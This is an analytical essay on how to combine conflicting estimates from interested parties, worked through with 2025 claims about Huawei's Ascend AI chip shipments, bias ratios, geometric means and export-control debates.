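Courts hear both sides of a case partly in the hope that each will expose the other's omissions. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between interested parties is not generally enough to achieve this if the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed. But the decision-maker needs less knowledge and sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the central condition as the requirement that at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

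The argument over Huawei's output nearly meets that condition. Nvidia wants officials to know if Huawei makes many chips, and supporters of export controls want them to know if it makes few.

The result also requires that the decision-maker be able to check the claims, since otherwise the party favored by the truth cannot prove its case. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision-maker can rely on two well-informed rivals when misreporting takes too much effort or risk to be worthwhile, but that people can often misreport with acceptable effort and risk. In 2025 the two sides were not even well informed. Huawei published no count, Nvidia's report cited other people's estimates, and press accounts of Jeffrey Kessler's testimony give no method for his figure of 200,000. Congress heard two opposing claims, and neither side could show that the other was wrong.

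Nvidia's dispute with Anthropic over smuggling was easier to assess because prosecutors later published details of shipments, shell companies and payments that anyone could compare with the two companies' statements.

### A procedure

When no party can prove its figure, an analyst can still combine the claims in a disciplined way:

1. Restate every claim as the same quantity, with the same unit, scope and period.
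2. Trace each claim to its origin, and merge claims that share one.
3. Note what each source gains from its figure and how accurate its earlier figures were.
4. Set a range for the bias, expressed as the ratio of the claim to the truth.
5. Divide each claim by its ratio and average the results on a logarithmic scale.
6. Compare the answer with evidence that does not depend on the parties.
7. Publish the answer both with and without the adjustment.

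Huawei's 2025 output is a good test because claims about it differed widely and a later count exists. The quantity to estimate is the number of finished Ascend chips Huawei shipped that year, regardless of who made their dies.

### Restating the claims

Kessler's claim is an upper limit on Huawei's production capacity, not a forecast of its sales. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports that he told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000". A company with stockpiled dies might sell more chips than its current suppliers could support. Bloomberg Law left out "at or below" and reported that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000", which turns the limit into a forecast. Nvidia's claim of 1 million was already a forecast of sales, so it needs no conversion.

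An article can contain several numbers that are easy to confuse. Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 finished Ascend chips for 2025, but they also calculated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 with enough memory. An analyst who recorded the larger number as the forecast would overstate it by 46%.

American companies also mix up dies and chips. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip sales points out that Huang was counting dies and that each Blackwell contains two, so the total was 3 million chips. Comparing Huang's 6 million with Huawei's finished chips would make Nvidia's lead look twice as large as it is.

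### Finding the shared sources

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also gave Congress the figure of 200,000 in June 2025. Lutnick and Kessler work for the same department, so their figures are almost certainly the same estimate. The geometric mean of 200,000 and 1 million is 447,000. Counting the 200,000 twice would lower it to 342,000 without any new evidence.

Several press reports can also repeat a single source. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) relied on the technology site Wccftech, which relied on a report by Vijay Rakesh, an analyst at the bank Mizuho. Together, the three provide only one forecast.

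Nvidia's figure of 1 million is harder to adjust because The Wire China found that the company had borrowed its figures from outside groups. An analyst who has already included those groups' forecasts learns little more from Nvidia's than which numbers the company chose to use. Its total is higher than both SemiAnalysis's 805,000 and the 700,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Bernstein, so Nvidia may have picked the highest forecast it could find.

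Estimates can also share errors without copying a number. If several equally accurate estimates have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth fewer independent ones:

independent estimates = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are worth only about 1.15 independent estimates, so the second and third add almost nothing. The errors in the three published estimates of chip smuggling are probably correlated, since all three draw on CNAS's work, though nobody has measured how strongly. Epoch AI also thanks the people who made the ChinaTalk and CNAS estimates for their feedback on its own. Such feedback helps catch mistakes, but it may also have brought the three estimates closer together.

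### Interest, record and the size of the bias

In June 2025 the Commerce Department benefited from a low figure for Huawei, while Nvidia benefited from a high one. An analyst can infer from these interests which way each might err, but not by how much.

A record of past forecasts would help an analyst judge the size of the adjustment, but neither party had a public one for Huawei's yearly output. By the later count, Kessler's figure was about 0.25 times Huawei's shipments and Nvidia's about 1.23 times. Applying those ratios to each side's next forecast would be a mistake, because a source's interest can change with the decision it has to defend. Officials' December forecast of "a few million" 910Cs was already several times too high, and an analyst who multiplied it by four to correct for Kessler's error would have made it far worse. By then the administration was approving H200 sales, and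 a strong Huawei helped to justify them.

Borrowing a ratio from another field is no safer. Martinez's ratio of 1.35 measures how much autocracies overstate their own economic growth, so it doesn't measure how accurately an American company describes a Chinese competitor.

For illustration only, suppose that Kessler's figure was half the truth and Nvidia's was 1.75 times the truth. Dividing each claim by its ratio gives:

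200,000 / 0.5 = 400,000

1,000,000 / 1.75 ≈ 571,000

The two results should be averaged on a logarithmic scale because errors of this kind are usually proportional. A claim of half the truth and a claim of twice the truth are equally wrong. Their geometric mean is the truth, while their ordinary average is 25% too high. Epoch AI does the same with prices. It assumes that Nvidia's H20 sold for between $10,000 and $15,000 in 2024, and uses the geometric mean, about $12,200. For Huawei:

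√(400,000 × 571,000) ≈ 478,000

The geometric mean of the unadjusted claims is 447,000. The adjustment raises the mean by 7%, because the two assumed biases nearly cancel.

### How much the assumptions matter

Other ratios give very different answers. The table shows the estimate of Huawei's 2025 shipments for nine combinations.

| Kessler's claim ÷ truth | Nvidia's claim is 1.25 × truth | Nvidia's claim is 1.75 × truth | Nvidia's claim is 2.5 × truth |
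|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 800,000 | 676,000 | 566,000 |
| 0.5 | 566,000 | 478,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.75 | 462,000 | 390,000 | 327,000 |

Nvidia's figure is five times Kessler's, so if both described the same quantity and bias were the only error, Nvidia's ratio would also have to be five times Kessler's. Ratios of 0.5 for Kessler and 1.75 for Nvidia differ by a factor of only 3.5, so the adjusted figures of 400,000 and 571,000 still disagree.

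But many pairs of ratios meet this condition. Ratios of 0.25 and 1.25 imply that Huawei shipped 800,000 chips, 0.5 and 2.5 imply 400,000, and 1 and 5 imply that Kessler was exactly right. An analyst can calculate how far apart the biases are from the two claims, but needs other evidence to estimate the true number.

An analyst who published this work in 2025 should therefore have reported the unadjusted figure of 447,000, the adjusted figure of 478,000, and the range of 327,000 to 800,000 that the different ratios produced. Readers who rejected those ratios could then have used their own.

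### Why the answer was too low

IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei chips, according to Khaleej Times. The illustrative estimate of 478,000 is 41% lower, and even the highest number in the table is slightly below IDC's count.

Most of the error came from Kessler's figure, which was a quarter of the later count rather than half, possibly because it left out chips with foreign parts. If so, the right correction was to add those chips back, rather than treat the gap as a bias and guess its size.

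The assumed ratio for Nvidia was also too high. Dividing Nvidia's claim of 1 million by 1.75 gave 571,000, which is further from 812,000 than the original claim was.

A comparison with the previous year could have exposed the problem with Kessler's number. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 450,000 Ascends in 2024, so a total of 200,000 in 2025 would have meant that output fell by more than half even though Huawei still had a large stock of dies and memory. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investment firm's summary of Reuters reporting on IDC data, says that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2025. If that is right, Huawei had probably passed 200,000 before Kessler testified on 12 June.

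Memory supply was a less useful check, because a stockpile large enough for 1.6 million 910Cs is compatible with Kessler's claim, Nvidia's claim and the estimate of 478,000.

The example also left out forecasts by people with less at stake in the rules. TechNode had published Mizuho's forecast of 700,000 in May 2025, almost a month before Kessler spoke. A bank has its own commercial interests, but Mizuho was not asking Congress to change or keep the controls. The geometric mean of its forecast and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 from September is 751,000. That is only 8% below IDC's count, and calculating it requires no bias ratios. When such estimates exist, an analyst should give them more weight than the claims of the main opponents.

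### Statements against interest

A claim that hurts the speaker's case avoids much of this guesswork, because the speaker's motive pushes the other way. Suppose Huawei's output is equally likely to be high or low. A supporter of controls, who would like it to be low, reports that it is high 60% of the time when that is true and 5% of the time when it is false. An opponent of controls reports that it is high 95% of the time when that is true and 50% when it is false. If each of them says "high", the probability that output really is high becomes:

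supporter: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 92%

opponent: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 66%

These percentages are invented, but the pattern matches Sobel and Crawford's result that an adviser's less convenient message covers a narrower range.

An analyst first has to establish that the statement is inconvenient for its source. Although SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 seems inconvenient for a firm that wanted tighter controls, Patel and colleagues used Huawei's strength to argue for stricter limits on memory and on the memory maker CXMT, which would have looked less urgent if Huawei were weak. Their forecast therefore deserves some extra trust, but less than a concession that was of no use to them. A high count of smuggled Blackwell chips from Nvidia would be easier to classify, because the company gains nothing obvious from admitting to one.

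A fact can also damage a speaker's case without the speaker realising it. Nvidia cited Huawei's stockpile of TSMC-made chips to make Huawei look strong, so it had an incentive to choose a high figure. Its figure of 2 to 3 million is therefore not a statement against interest, even though Lennart Heim saw the stockpile as a sign that the controls were working. The figure is only as credible as the Reuters reporting that Nvidia cited for it.

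### "Even if" arguments

An analyst can sometimes avoid a dispute over a figure by accepting the opponent's number and showing that the conclusion does not change. McGuire did this when he doubled his own estimate of Huawei's 2025 output to 800,000 chips and still put Huawei at only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. His conclusion held even though his main estimate was too low.

The same argument works with Nvidia's own number. One million 910Cs, at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second each, would have provided 0.75 million petaflops. Nvidia's output for 2025, calculated from the company's own statements about volumes, was about 9 million:

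0.752 / 8.99 ≈ 8.4%

With Kessler's 200,000, the share would be 1.7%. An analyst can also calculate how large the disputed number would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Huawei would have needed about 6 million 910Cs to produce half as much computing power as Nvidia, and about 12 million to equal it. No forecast for 2025 came close to either number, so the conclusion that Huawei could not supply the world holds at both 200,000 and 1 million.

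An "even if" argument still depends on the numbers it does not question. McGuire took Nvidia's output from Jensen Huang, who had an interest in impressing investors. Epoch AI checked some of Huang's figures against Nvidia's revenue. It estimated that Nvidia had shipped 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025, about 15% fewer than Huang's 3 million, but slightly more of the older Hopper chips than Huang had said. If Nvidia's whole output had been 15% lower, Huawei's share on Nvidia's forecast would rise from 8.4% to 9.8%, which would not change the conclusion.

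The method also fails when the answer depends on the disputed number. IDC counted about 4 million AI accelerators shipped in China in 2025. Huawei would have been a minor supplier with 200,000 of them, or 5%, and a major one with 1 million, or 25%. To judge whether American sales would take customers from Huawei, an analyst needs to know which figure is closer to the truth, and McGuire's comparison with Nvidia's worldwide output doesn't show that.

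People may also mistakenly treat a number accepted for the sake of argument as an admission. McGuire assumed, but never claimed, that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025. An opponent of controls who wrote that "even McGuire" put the number that high would be using his caution against him and wrongly giving the figure the extra credibility of a statement against interest.

### Correcting twice

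Many published estimates already include an adjustment for bias. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of about 530,000 H100e from diversion cases allows for false or overstated allegations. A reader who distrusts prosecutors might take off another 20%, which would lower the estimate to 424,000 but count the same doubt twice.

An analyst can make the same mistake with Kessler's figure. If Kessler counted only chips with Chinese parts, adding the other chips would already bring his total into line with everyone else's. Dividing by 0.5 as well would double a number that no longer needed correcting. An analyst must therefore read how a source reached its figure before applying any ratio to it. If the source does not explain this, the analyst should show results for both possibilities.

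### Treating the midpoint as neutral

Averaging two opposed claims can give a wrong figure, although journalists and officials often assume that the truth lies about halfway between them. In this case the average of 200,000 and 1 million, 600,000, was 26% below IDC's count, and the geometric mean was 45% below it. Averaging the 1960 forecasts of Soviet missiles would also have given a wrong figure.

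Anyone who knows that officials will average competing claims can also shift the result by making a more extreme claim. If Nvidia had forecast 2 million instead of 1 million, the ordinary average would have risen from 600,000 to 1.1 million, and the geometric mean from 447,000 to 632,000. Geometric averaging reduces the reward for exaggeration but does not remove it. Counting claims with a common origin as one helps more, because a party then needs its own evidence to gain any weight.

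### Dismissing a claim for its motive

Nvidia's forecast for 2025 was more accurate than the Commerce Department's, so an analyst who rejected it because of Nvidia's interest in sales, and kept the department's, would have had the worse figure. The department also had a motive, though a less visible one.

An analyst needs to assess a figure separately from the argument built on it. Gregory Allen hopes that Congress and the White House will hesitate before accepting Nvidia's numbers, "and the interpretation of those numbers", at face value. In 2025 the interpretation was much less reliable than the numbers. A discount large enough to correct Nvidia's claim about world demand would have made its sales forecast badly inaccurate.

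### The analyst's own interests

Analysts also have views and employers. Patel and colleagues published their forecast for Huawei in the same article as their advice on which Chinese companies Washington should restrict. That does not make their forecast wrong, and readers can allow for their views because they are easy to see. The Wire China also disclosed such interests when it quoted critics of Nvidia's report, noting that Allen supports export controls and that McGuire had worked on them in government. A note under the article adds that its writer used to work at the Council on Foreign Relations, which now employs McGuire.

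The adjustment gives an analyst room to favour one side. A supporter of controls could choose ratios of 0.75 and 2.5, on the grounds that officials are fairly reliable and Nvidia is not, and conclude that Huawei shipped 327,000 chips. An opponent could choose 0.25 and 1.25 and get 800,000. Each could describe the result as corrected for bias. The opponent's figure would have been almost exactly right, but an analyst could not have known that from the procedure in 2025.

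An analyst can make this harder by writing down the ratios and the reasons for them before calculating the result. It also helps to imagine the same claim coming from the other side. Someone who would halve a figure from Nvidia but accept it from a think tank should be able to say what the think tank knows that Nvidia doesn't. Publishing the calculation, as Epoch AI does for its model of Nvidia's sales, lets critics change an assumption and see the effect on the result. The most demanding precaution is to have a second person, with opposite views on export controls, choose the ratios independently. If one of them gets 330,000 and the other 800,000, the published estimate should include both numbers.
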